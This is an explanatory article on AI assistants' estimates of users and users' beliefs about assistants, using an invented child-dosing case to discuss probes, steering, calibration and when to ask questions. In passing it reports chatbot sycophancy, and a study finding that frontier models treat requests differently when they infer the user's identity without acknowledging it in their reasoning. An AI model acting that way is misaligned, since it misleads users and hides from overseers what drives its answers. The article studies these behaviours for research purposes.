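# Communicating an AI system's uncertainty about a user's situation and estimating what users believe about the system

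## What the system believes about the user, and what the user believes about the system

An AI system that gives advice relies on an estimate of who the user is, what they need and what they already know. The user, in turn, relies on an idea of what information the system has, what it can do and what it will do with a question. A mistake in either can make an otherwise sound answer harmful. Researchers in human-computer interaction have studied users' ideas about machines since the 1980s, but proposals to show people what a chatbot has inferred about them are much more recent.

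The following case and its figures are invented. A parent asks the health assistant in their clinic's app for the right dose of paracetamol for a fever. The patient is the parent's six-year-old, but the parent doesn't mention this because the app carries the clinic's logo and they assume the assistant has the family's medical record, including the child's date of birth. The assistant has only the question, from which it computes an 80 per cent probability that the patient is an adult and a 20 per cent probability that the patient is a child. A child's dose depends on age or weight and is smaller than an adult's, and too much paracetamol can damage the liver.

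### Four things to keep apart

| | What it is | In the fever case |
|---|---|---|
| Real situation | The facts about the user and the need | The patient is six, and the assistant has no record |
| Situation estimate | What the system believes about the user's circumstances, held as probabilities | Adult 80 per cent, child 20 per cent |
| Mental model | What the user believes about what the system knows, can do and will do | The assistant has the record, so it knows the patient's age |
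| Estimated mental model | The system's or designer's estimate of the user's mental model | The developers put the chance that a user believes this at 5 per cent |

"Believes" is shorthand when the subject is a machine. It means that the system computes a probability and that its answers depend on it.

The person reporting a situation can be wrong about it. If a parent guesses that a child weighs 30 kilograms when the child weighs 20, an assistant that asks every sensible question and doses by weight will still recommend a dose 50% too high. The assistant can also misjudge the situation when the parent has made no mistake, for example by assuming the patient is an adult and recommending an adult's dose for a six-year-old.

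An error in the user's mental model also leads to the same dose. A parent who knew that the assistant had only the one sentence would have typed the age. A parent who believes that the answer came from the child's own record also has little reason to question it. The estimated mental model can be wrong too. Developers who think that 5 per cent of users make this mistake may decide that a notice about medical records is not worth the screen space. If the true share is 20 per cent, 200 users in every 1,000 hold the false belief, not the 50 the developers planned for. Overestimating the share does less harm, but it means that people who never supposed the assistant had their record must read a warning they don't need.

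A mismatch is a difference between what one side believes about the other and what is true, large enough to change a decision. The parent's belief about the record is a mismatch. A false belief about which company built the assistant would not be one, because the dose would be the same.

These errors also reinforce one another, because an assistant with a poor estimate of what users believe about it will also have a poor estimate of the users. Suppose that of 1,000 people asking about a fever, 500 ask for an adult and 500 for a child. Everyone asking for an adult leaves the age out, and so do 125 of those asking for a child. Of the 625 questions with no age, 125 are therefore about a child, which matches the assistant's estimate of 20 per cent. But a parent who thinks the assistant already has the date of birth will always leave the age out. Among people with that belief, a missing age carries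 no information, so the probability of a child is back at 50 per cent, assuming that they also split evenly between adults and children.

### Norman's three models

*Cognitive Engineering* (1986), by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, gave designers their standard account of how users form beliefs about a system. It distinguishes the Design Model, which is the designer's own conception of the system, from the System Image, which is everything the user meets, including knobs, displays, manuals and error messages. Users never see the Design Model, so they build their own conception, the User's Model, by interpreting the System Image.

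Norman's refrigerator had two controls, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food". The labels suggested that each control set the temperature of its own compartment, but the two interacted. Norman suspected that the refrigerator had only one cooling mechanism and one thermostat, and thought a plain description of this would have made adjusting the temperatures manageable. Without that description, and with a 24-hour wait to see the result of any change, the controls were almost impossible to work.

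The clinic's logo has the same effect as those labels. The developers know that the assistant has no access to records, but nothing on the screen shows this to the parent. Norman's later essay *Design as Communication* adds that people need reasons as well as methods. A greyed-out menu command, for example, shows that an option is unavailable but not why. By the same argument, an assistant that asks for the patient's age will get it, but if it also explains that it has no medical record, the parent will have a better mental model for the next question.

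### Trust and reliance

A user's mental model of a system can help or harm by affecting what the user does with the system's advice. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from aviation and industrial control. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse of automation as overreliance on it, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. They defined disuse as neglect or underuse, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. They reserved "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard to the effect on human performance. Including this category means users don't get the blame by default. It might apply to a clinic that replaced a form with a required age field with an open chat box, without considering what parents would leave out.

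Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, link belief to behaviour. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a system. A parent at three in the morning, with the clinic shut, may follow an assistant they do not much trust. Neither a questionnaire about trust nor a count of how often people follow advice is therefore enough on its own.

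The main terms can now have exact meanings:

- **Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement proves right. The assistant is calibrated at 80 per cent if, among all the patients to whom it gives that probability of being an adult, 80 in 100 are adults.
- **Trust calibration** is agreement between how far a user trusts a system and how far it deserves trust on the task.
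- **Over-reliance** is accepting the system's output when it is wrong.
- **Under-reliance** is rejecting the system's output when it is right.
- **Override** is a user's decision to set aside a recommendation, an alert or an assumption that the system has made. A parent who reads "for an adult" and types "the patient is six" has overridden an assumption. Overriding correct advice is a case of under-reliance.

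Calibration describes a large set of cases, so a perfectly calibrated assistant can still be wrong about this child. Calibration also does not guarantee that an assistant is useful. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, distinguishes it from discrimination, the ability to tell one kind of case from another. An assistant that gave 50 per cent for all 1,000 fever questions would be calibrated but would help nobody, because its answers would not discriminate between cases.

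Calibrated trust has a similar limitation. A user who trusts a system exactly as far as its record warrants will still accept some of its wrong answers, unless something distinguishes them from the right ones. Lee and See's notion of specificity is that a person's trust can attach to the whole system or to one of its functions. The parent, for example, should trust the assistant's knowledge of dosing but distrust its knowledge of who is ill. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) argues that distrust deserves attention in its own right because it is warranted when a system is untrustworthy. The paper also distinguishes the trustworthiness a user perceives from the trustworthiness a system has. The clinic's logo raises perceived trustworthiness without making the system more trustworthy.

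### Doubt about the user and doubt about the answer

An assistant that knows pharmacology thoroughly may still not know whom it is advising. Matsnev draws this distinction for software agents by separating "request uncertainty", which measures whether the user's goal is fully specified, from "action confidence", which measures how sure the agent is of its next step, given its current understanding of the task. If someone asks a shopping agent for a shirt without naming a size or colour, the request is incomplete and the agent should ask for more detail. Even with a complete request, the agent may have trouble choosing among many similar shirts, in which case it should be cautious. A single confidence score does not distinguish between these two problems.

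A single score can also mislead the user. Suppose that the assistant is 99 per cent sure of the correct adult dose, and that an adult dose is never right for a child. The chance that its adult answer suits this patient is then:

P(right) = P(adult) × P(right if adult) + P(child) × P(right if child) = 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0 ≈ 0.79

If an assistant displayed "99 per cent confident", the figure would be its confidence in the dosing table, but the parent would take it as confidence about the child. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, write the same kind of sum over the tasks a user might have in mind, and call the doubt that comes from missing information "underspecification uncertainty". Their example is the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out, which has different answers in different countries.

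Statisticians also distinguish between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains that "epistemic" comes from the Greek for knowledge and "aleatoric" from the Latin *alea*, for dice. On the usual definitions, more information would remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about the patient's age looks epistemic, since the parent knows it. Uncertainty about whether the fever will have gone down by midnight is closer to aleatoric.

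"More information" usually means more training data, but no amount of training data contains this patient's age. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves the general point with a simple example. A coin is tossed and the result is hidden. All the training examples come from place A, where the labels are random and unrelated to the coin. The question is about place B, where the label is the result of the toss. A million more examples from A still leave one full bit of uncertainty about the label at B, while a single observation at B removes it. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which sources of information are available.

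Young distinguishes three kinds of doubt, and the fever case has all of them. More past conversations would sharpen the assistant's estimate of how many fever questions concern children. Only new information, such as the parent's answer to a question, will settle whether this patient is a child. Nothing available tonight will settle how fast the fever falls. The first two kinds can overlap, because a better-trained assistant may pick up hints in the wording that a weaker one misses, but the parent's sentence contains no hints. In information theory, the assistant's 80/20 split amounts to 0.72 bits of doubt, which a truthful answer to "how old is the patient?" reduces to zero.

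Kirchhof and colleagues go further and argue that the two traditional labels, reducible and irreducible, lose their meaning in conversation. The doubt about age is irreducible given only the words typed so far, but reducible if the assistant can still ask, so the label changes when the assistant stops asking. They accept that the terms remain useful in training, for instance in choosing which data to collect. The labels are of little help to the designer of an advice system, who needs to know which source of information would remove the doubt and how much of a burden it would be for the user to supply it.

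### A proposal to display the estimate

Besides asking the user, a system can display its uncertainty about the user's situation. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) proposed that chatbots should have dashboards, as cars do, with live readings of two internal models. Its User Model is the neural network's model of the user, which corresponds to the situation estimate. Its System Model is the network's model of itself, which might register, for example, whether it is producing fiction or fact. Neither is the user's model of the system, which is what Norman's term "User's Model" refers to. Norman noted in a 1986 footnote that an intelligent program might build its own model of the person using it and that people already called this a "user model" too, and the term still has both meanings.

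Viégas and Wattenberg introduce the User Model with the example of a chatbot writing in Portuguese, where speakers often have to choose a gender for the person they address. ChatGPT used masculine forms for a user who wanted help choosing clothes for a formal event, then switched to feminine forms when the user mentioned a dress. The Portuguese made visible an inference that English would have hidden. Viégas and Wattenberg reason that users would want to see such inferences wherever advice depends on them, and would want this more as the stakes rise.

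They called the argument tentative and untested because they had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of either model in a large system. Two years later, in *Dashboards for AI*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) could cite more evidence. Researchers had located many individual features inside language models and had shown that altering some of them changes the output predictably. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) had also built a working prototype, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. Viégas and Wattenberg still considered it a wide-open question which features are worth displaying, and to whom.

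One use suggested in 2023 closely fits the fever case. The system would tell users in real time that it may be confused about whether it is dealing with an adult or a child. A line reading "patient: adult 80 per cent, child 20 per cent" would give the parent a reason to type the age. It would also be evidence that the assistant does not have the child's record, since the date of birth would settle the question. A tired parent may well correct the age without drawing that conclusion.

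## Reading out the system's estimate and checking its calibration

A language model does not store a figure such as "patient: adult 80 per cent" where developers can look it up, so they need another way to get it before an assistant can display it. They can keep the estimate outside the model and update it with a formula, ask the model questions, or measure activity inside the network as it processes the conversation. These methods can give different figures for the same conversation, and any of the figures can be wrong about the patient.

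### Updating an explicit belief

Developers who hold the situation estimate outside the model keep it as a list of probabilities, and a program revises the list with Bayes' rule each time the user supplies evidence. For the fever case the rule is:

P(child | evidence) = P(evidence | child) × P(child) / [P(evidence | child) × P(child) + P(evidence | adult) × P(adult)]

The assistant starts with a 20 per cent probability that the request is for a child. The parent then adds that tablets are a problem. Suppose 40 per cent of people asking for a child mention this, against 5 per cent of people asking for an adult (both figures are invented). The probability of a child rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04), or 67 per cent. A developer who doubts the result can see which numbers went into it.

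The main weakness of this calculation is that it depends on those numbers. If 10 per cent of people asking for an adult also mentioned tablets, the estimate would be 50 per cent instead of 67. Overlapping clues cause another error. If the parent then says that the patient spat out the last tablet, a program that gives this remark the same weight as the first will raise its estimate from 67 to 94 per cent, although the second remark mostly repeats the first.

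A language model can supply the missing probabilities. In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) built a shopping assistant around an explicit probabilistic model of the customer's preferences, and prompted a language model for the conditional probabilities. This avoids collecting data, but any error in the language model's predictions of how customers behave carries over into the estimate.

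Leaving the updating to the model as well is riskier. Filbry (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise their beliefs during a conversation. With modern reasoning and the ability to run code, they did far better and could closely approximate even updated probabilities that have no exact formula. Code fixes the arithmetic, but the assistant still needs an estimate of how many parents mention tablets.

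Developers also can't infer the estimate from the assistant's behaviour. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) points out that many different beliefs can lead to the same action, so a model can act as Bayes' rule recommends without doing any Bayesian computation. For example, an assistant that asks for the patient's age might put the chance that the patient is a child at 20 per cent or at 60.

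### Asking the model to state its assumptions

The easiest way to get a system's estimate is to ask the system for it. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) call their version of this method Verbalized Assumptions in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They were studying sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to affirm whatever users say or have done, and suspected that it came from the chatbots' wrong assumptions about what users want.

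In the open-ended version, the model is prompted to describe its three most likely "mental models" of the user and give each a probability before it replies. Here, a "mental model" is a situation estimate, not a user's belief about the system. One user with breast cancer asked how long their hair would take to grow back after chemotherapy. Qwen-32B gave a probability of 0.5 that the user wanted practical information, 0.3 that they needed emotional support, and 0.2 that they were worried about their appearance.

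These probabilities may not reflect the evidence in each question. Cheng and colleagues print one example from each of six models, all on unrelated questions. Four of the examples split the probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other two split it 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Six examples are too few to be sure, but estimates based on the evidence would probably vary more. Even if the numbers follow a stock pattern, the order of the assumptions may be informative.

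In the structured version, the model gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of nine fixed dimensions, such as "validation-seeking" or "user rightness". Scores are easier to compare than descriptions, but their meaning is unclear. Under one prompt, the model must report a belief about how much the user is seeking validation, while under another it must treat its scores as probabilistic beliefs. A score of 0.8 could therefore mean a strong need or an 80 per cent chance of some need. Calibration can be checked only if the score has the second meaning.

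Three people rated 90 messages on the same dimensions to check the scores. The largest models reached an AUC of about 0.72 against these ratings, which means that given one message the raters scored high and one they scored low, the model ranked the pair as the raters did about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. However, the raters were outside observers and could have misjudged the users too.

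Another result from Cheng and colleagues suggests that the models tend to overestimate how much users want reassurance from an AI. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Some participants judged what the poster wanted from other people, and 68 per cent of their answers were emotional support or reassurance. Others imagined putting the same question to an AI, and the share fell to 54 per cent. For messages written to hint at a wish for reassurance, the share was 94 per cent when the question was put to people and 58 per cent when it was put to an AI. The models gave high validation-seeking scores, averaging above 0.72. These scores can't be compared directly with shares of answers, but a second comparison supported the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues argue that models learn from conversations between people and don't adjust for what people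 want from a machine.

Asking can also change what it is meant to measure. When the models had to state structured assumptions first, their replies could become more sycophantic. A developer can avoid this by asking in a separate copy of the conversation, but then the stated assumption may not be the one that shaped the reply. *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for this concern. It found that frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can behave differently when they infer that the user is a particular AI researcher. For instance, they could be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The models rarely acknowledged the influence of the user's identity in their reasoning.

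### Multiple-choice questions in several orders

A multiple-choice question avoids some of the trouble with free text. The developer gives the model the conversation, asks whether the patient is (A) an adult or (B) a child, and reads off the model's probability for each letter being the next word. This gives a proper distribution over the options without the model having to write a number.

Language models are sensitive to the order of the options, so the developer should ask again with the options moved round. Suppose that the assistant gives 90 per cent to "adult" when it is option A and 70 per cent when it is option B. The average is 80 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

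Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used this method on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote four question templates and rotated the options so that every answer appeared in every position. If the model's top prediction was not a letter, they let it continue for a few steps, and dropped that version of the question if no letter came. Failure to get any usable answer was rare, averaging below 5 per cent, although for Llama-3.1-8B it happened in 14.4 per cent of conversations on the question of political orientation.

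On average, 72 to 78 per cent of the versions of a question, which differed in wording or order, produced the majority answer. Averaging the estimates hides this disagreement, so a developer should also keep the spread. For example, estimates of 90 and 70 per cent have the same average as estimates of 100 and 60 per cent, but they vary less.

Rotating the options does not fix a badly chosen set. If the only choices are "adult" and "child", a question about a 15-year-old has to be assigned to one of them. A model with no information about the patient's age must still divide 100 per cent of the probability between the letters.

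### How linear probes work

A probe reads the estimate from the network's activations, the numbers that the model computes at each layer as it processes text. In Llama-3.1-8B, one layer produces 4,096 of them for each word or part of a word. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results with a constant to get a score *z*, and converts the score to a probability:

P(adult) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

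A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a score of 1.39 gives 80 per cent. To train the probe, developers collect activations from many labelled conversations and adjust the probe's weights until its predictions fit the labels, leaving the language model unchanged. Chen, Wu and colleagues used this approach in *What Kind of User Are You?* and found directions in the activations of several chatbots that correspond to inferences about the user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status.

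What a probe measures depends on where its labels come from. A probe trained on labels from users' own records learns to predict who the user is. If the labels come from scripted remarks such as "I don't have much money", it learns to detect similar remarks. If they come from the model's answers to questions, it learns to predict what the model would answer. Cheng and colleagues trained probes to predict Gemini's scores from Llama's activations. Such probes can predict those scores accurately without reporting Llama's own estimate.

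A probe can also find information that has no effect on the model's replies. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means adding the probe's direction to the model's activations while it writes and checking whether the reply changes. When Cheng and colleagues used steering to strengthen assumptions they expected to cause sycophancy, such as that the user needs emotional support, the replies generally became more validating. They warn that this does not identify a unique internal assumption, because the direction might capture language features that accompany the assumption instead.

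### Belief Self-Distillation, step by step

Holmov and colleagues designed Belief Self-Distillation so that the same small set of numbers could be both read and altered. The method uses two identical copies of a language model, a teacher and a student, whose parameters stay fixed during training.

1. The researchers put multiple-choice questions about the user to the model, with the whole conversation in view, and average the answers over reordered options. The questions cover 13 attributes, including gender, income and trust in AI. The resulting probabilities are the training target.
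2. The teacher processes the conversation alone. A learned matrix, A, compresses its activations at one layer into a vector of 128 numbers.
3. The student receives one of the multiple-choice questions but never the conversation. A second learned matrix, B, adds the 128-number vector to its activations.
4. The student answers. Training adjusts A and B to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the target.
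5. After training, probes on the vector read out the attributes. To change a belief, the researchers work out how the average vector differs between, say, users the model takes for men and users it takes for women, and add that difference through B.

If the target is 80 per cent adult and a student with no information answers 50–50, the divergence is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or 0.28 bits. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. The student has no other access to the conversation, so it can match the target only if the vector conveys the belief.

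The researchers trained and tested the method on about 58,000 conversations, roughly half of them real chats and the rest adversarial prompts. They scored the probes with macro-F1, which combines false alarms and misses for each category, then weights all categories equally so that a probe can't score well by always guessing the most common one. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the 128 numbers scored 0.67, compared with 0.70 for probes on all 4,096 activations, so the compression lost little.

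The vector's main advantage was in changing beliefs. The table shows the share of the model's answers that flipped after steering and the results for probes trained on scripted cues.

| Model | Flipped through the vector | Flipped through raw activations | Flipped at random | Cue-trained probe on scripted cues (macro-F1) | Same probe on natural conversations (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
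| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% | 0.98 | 0.40 |

The Llama result is by far the strongest. On Qwen3-8B, random changes flipped more than a quarter of the answers, and the steering vector flipped only about twice as many. Steering also wasn't very selective. On Llama, attributes the researchers had not targeted also flipped 37 per cent of the time on average. A control that changed the model's estimate of a user's income could therefore also change its estimates of their education or politics.

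The last two columns are relevant to any probe trained on made-up examples. The scripted conversations opened with a plain statement about the user, followed by an unrelated task. Probes trained on them were almost perfect on other scripted conversations but fell close to the chance level of about 0.34 on natural ones, because they had learned to recognise the opening statement. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations with Llama, and 0.72 when the user stated the attribute outright.

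That comparison favours the natural-conversation probes, because the "correct" answers for natural conversations were the model's own multiple-choice answers, which those probes had been trained on. The fall to 0.43 shows that the cue-trained probes disagreed with the model's answers, but not how often either set of probes was right about the users.

The vectors for different users were also very similar. They centred on a default user, whom all three models represented as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign, though only "benign" had high confidence. A single sentence about a fever provides little evidence for moving a model's estimate away from such a default. Holmov and colleagues also found that a model's estimate of a user's intentions affects whether it refuses a request.

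### What the model believes may not be true

Each of these readouts can describe the model's belief perfectly even when that belief is wrong about the person, as Holmov and colleagues acknowledge. Other researchers have compared such beliefs with facts that users supplied about themselves, and the two often matched poorly.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, asked the model Kimi K2.6 to infer seven facts about users from single real conversations. The model beat a rule that always guesses the most common group on only two of them, gender and English proficiency. For age, it scored 50.5 out of 100, against 52.8 for the rule. Linear probes on two smaller models did better than guessing in some layers, but the best scored only about 40 when the probes had to distinguish all the groups in the data.

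Longer histories help more with some attributes and groups than with others. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users had stated their demographic details and asked Llama-3.3-70B to infer age, gender and country from the rest. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. It correctly identified 89 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women, and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. Its written explanations relied on stereotypes, treating technical questions as a sign of a man and contemporary interests as a sign of youth.

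In the fever case, the dose depends on the patient, but all these studies estimate attributes of the user. If a parent asked about a six-year-old, a probe for the user's age would correctly output "adult". The clinic's developers would need to train a readout for the patient's age group, which is not among Holmov and colleagues' 13 attributes.

A correct readout may also explain little of the system's advice. Neplenbroek and colleagues appended questions about salaries, medical care and other matters to existing conversations. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap was at most $571, while individual conversations could shift the recommendation by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. People who had been discussing pets, for example, were more likely to be told to see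 a doctor. A panel showing gender and age would not have shown the topic's influence.

### Checking the estimate against known facts

To check calibration, the clinic needs conversations for which it knows the patient's age. With consent, it could compare a sample of the assistant's estimates with the appointment records. The sample has to include parents who never mentioned an age, because checking only conversations in which the age came up later would miss the people most at risk.

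Suppose the assistant marked 100 conversations "80% adult", but according to the records only 65 of the patients were adults. The calibration gap is 80 − 65 = 15 percentage points, so the assistant was overconfident that the patients were adults. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because if the true rate were 80%, the number of adults in a sample of 100 would typically differ from 80 by about 4.

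The Brier score is another measure of the same forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and what happened (1 for an adult, 0 for a child), so a lower score is better.

Brier score at 80% = [65 × (0.80 − 1)² + 35 × (0.80 − 0)²] / 100 = (2.6 + 22.4) / 100 = 0.25

Brier score at 65% = [65 × (0.65 − 1)² + 35 × (0.65 − 0)²] / 100 = (7.96 + 14.79) / 100 = 0.2275

An assistant that always said "50 per cent" would also have scored 0.25. The tested assistant's overconfidence had cancelled out everything it gained by using the fact that most of the patients were adults.

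The two scores differ by 0.0225, the square of the 15-point gap. In general, if a group contains a share *q* of adults and the assistant always says *p*, the score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for miscalibration and is zero when p equals q. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief, which is why statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The second term remains until the assistant can tell the adults from the children, for instance by asking.

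An assistant usually gives many different probabilities, so assessors often sort them into bins, such as 70 to 80 per cent and 80 to 90 per cent. In each bin, they measure the gap between the average stated probability and the share of cases in which the assistant was right. The expected calibration error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure because the expected calibration error depends on where the bins fall. It also reports the average gap with its sign, which shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

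Once the clinic knows the gap, it can correct the figures without changing the model. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, mentions temperature scaling, which divides the score behind each probability by a constant fitted on separate data. Turning 80 per cent into 65 means reducing the score from 1.39 to 0.62, so the constant is about 2.2. The correction works only while the users stay similar. If the clinic starts advertising the assistant to new parents, the share of children will rise and the developers will have to fit the constant again.

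### Overconfidence in stated confidence

Most calibration research concerns a model's confidence in its answers to test questions, not about the user. This research is still relevant because a developer who asks the assistant "how sure are you that this is an adult?" gets the same kind of output. The position paper describes stated confidence as generated text. On this account, models have learned how people express confidence but not how often those people are right.

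*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy depended heavily on difficulty. In one test, which resembles a situation estimate, the model is told a person's sex and minimum age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within a set number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, the models averaged 34.2 per cent confidence, but their chance of being right, calculated from life tables, was 9.6 per cent. When it had to be within 20 years, they were underconfident, averaging 80.5 per cent confidence against a 92.0 per cent chance of being right.

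The models also tended to round their confidence figures. On this test, 91.4 per cent of the figures from models without built-in reasoning were multiples of five, compared with 61.1 per cent from reasoning models. The reasoning models' confidence also followed the true probabilities more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

Not all models are overconfident, however. ConfidenceBench tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, with lower scores being better. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25 per cent confidence will score 0.1875 on average. Five models did worse, with the worst scoring 0.367. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

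One of these types resembles the fever question because the necessary fact was missing. For example, models had to give the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models generally stated a probability of 25 per cent, although they guessed correctly more often than that. They could evidently tell that information was missing when the question made it obvious and the prompt asked for a probability. A parent's question about a dose doesn't make the missing information obvious or ask for a probability.

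The answer format also affects how often a model expresses unwarranted certainty, at least for small models. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B puzzles such as this one: a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one, so is it in the blue? The model should express doubt, but it expressed certainty in 14 per cent of such cases when it answered in words and 27 per cent when it could say "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it wrongly chose 5 in 80 per cent of cases. The experiment used one small model with its reasoning switched off, but *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, which gave near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time whether or not they were right.

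A model's activations may contain a better estimate than the one it states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found a direction in models' activations that indicated, with good calibration, whether an answer was correct. The direction for stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. When they steered the stated figure to match the internal signal, calibration error fell substantially. The clinic therefore has a reason to test a probe of the activations alongside the assistant's own statement and use whichever agrees better with the records.

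### Why calibration must be checked by user group

An estimate can be calibrated overall and still be wrong for each group of users. Suppose the clinic corrects the assistant's estimate from 80 per cent to 65 per cent, which matches the share of adult patients across all 100 conversations. The patient was an adult in 25 of the 50 conversations that came through the clinic's app and in 40 of the 50 that came through its public website. (These figures are also invented.) The assistant now overstates the chance that a patient is an adult by 15 percentage points for app users and understates it by 15 points for website users, and the two errors cancel out in the overall figure.

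The app users have more to lose, because the error makes a child more likely to get an adult dose. They may also be more likely than website users to assume the assistant has their records, which would explain the difference. If the assistant estimated 50 per cent for app users and 80 per cent for website users, its estimates would be calibrated for both groups and the overall Brier score would fall from 0.2275 to 0.205.

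Such differences occur in real data. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) measured the overconfidence of a conventional classifier, not a language model, in groups defined by ethnicity and education, and found that it ranged from 1.7 percentage points in one group to 11.6 in another. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, warn that language models' confidence estimates also differ by race, gender and age, and that this could add to inequities in healthcare. Zaman and Garimella measured correct answers rather than confidence, and found a large gap between men and women that was not visible in their overall score for gender.

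People belong to several groups at once, and a system might be well calibrated for women and for older people but badly calibrated for older women. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, including overlapping ones. The list still has to contain the right groups, and *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) addresses how to find badly calibrated regions that nobody had thought to name.

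Dividing the conversations into groups leaves fewer to check in each. With 100 conversations, a 15-point gap was clear evidence of a problem, but with 20, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 9 points, so the clinic would need more conversations before drawing a conclusion about a small group. It also has to know which group each user belongs to. Asking users is safer than letting the model infer it, because a model that often mistakes women for men would put them in the wrong group and hide the error the clinic was looking for.

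## Deciding whether to ask, state the assumption or use a safe default

Suppose the clinic's assistant estimates a 20 per cent chance that the patient is a child, and the clinic has checked that estimate against its records. The assistant could give the parent the adult dose, give a child's dose to be safe, or ask how old the patient is. The best reply depends on both how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be.

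### Comparing the expected losses

The expected loss of a reply is the cost of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. The costs here are invented and have no units. Treating a child as an adult costs 100, because it leads to an overdose. Treating an adult as a child costs 5, because the dose will be too weak to do much good. Asking costs 2, for the delay and the trouble of answering. If *q* is the probability that the patient is a child, then:

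Loss (assume an adult) = 100q

Loss (assume a child) = 5(1 − q)

Loss (ask) = 2

Asking is better than assuming an adult when 100*q* is more than 2, or *q* is above 0.02. It is better than assuming a child when 5(1 − *q*) is more than 2, or *q* is below 0.6.

| Probability of a child | Assume an adult | Assume a child | Ask | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 4.95 | 2 | Assume an adult |
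| 0.05 | 5 | 4.75 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.20 | 20 | 4 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.50 | 50 | 2.5 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.70 | 70 | 1.5 | 2 | Assume a child |

The assistant should therefore ask even when it is 95 per cent sure that the patient is an adult. A developer who told it to ask only when it was less than 90 per cent sure would be ignoring the stakes. Asking helps most when *q* is about 0.048, where both assumptions have an expected loss of about 4.8. At 50–50, where the assistant is most uncertain, asking reduces the expected loss by only 0.5 compared with giving the child's dose.

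Some calibration errors make no difference to this decision. If the assistant reports that the share of children is 20 per cent and the records show 35 per cent, it should ask either way. But if it reports 1 per cent when the true share is 5 per cent, it will skip the question and give the adult dose, with an expected loss of 5 instead of 2. The clinic should check the estimates near the lower limit most carefully.

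The limits also depend on how bad somebody decides each outcome is. If the clinic's doctors rate the harm of an overdose at 1,000, the lower limit falls to 0.002. The upper limit stays at 0.6, but it relies on a simplification, because an assistant that was 70 per cent sure the patient was a child would still need an age or weight to give a dose.

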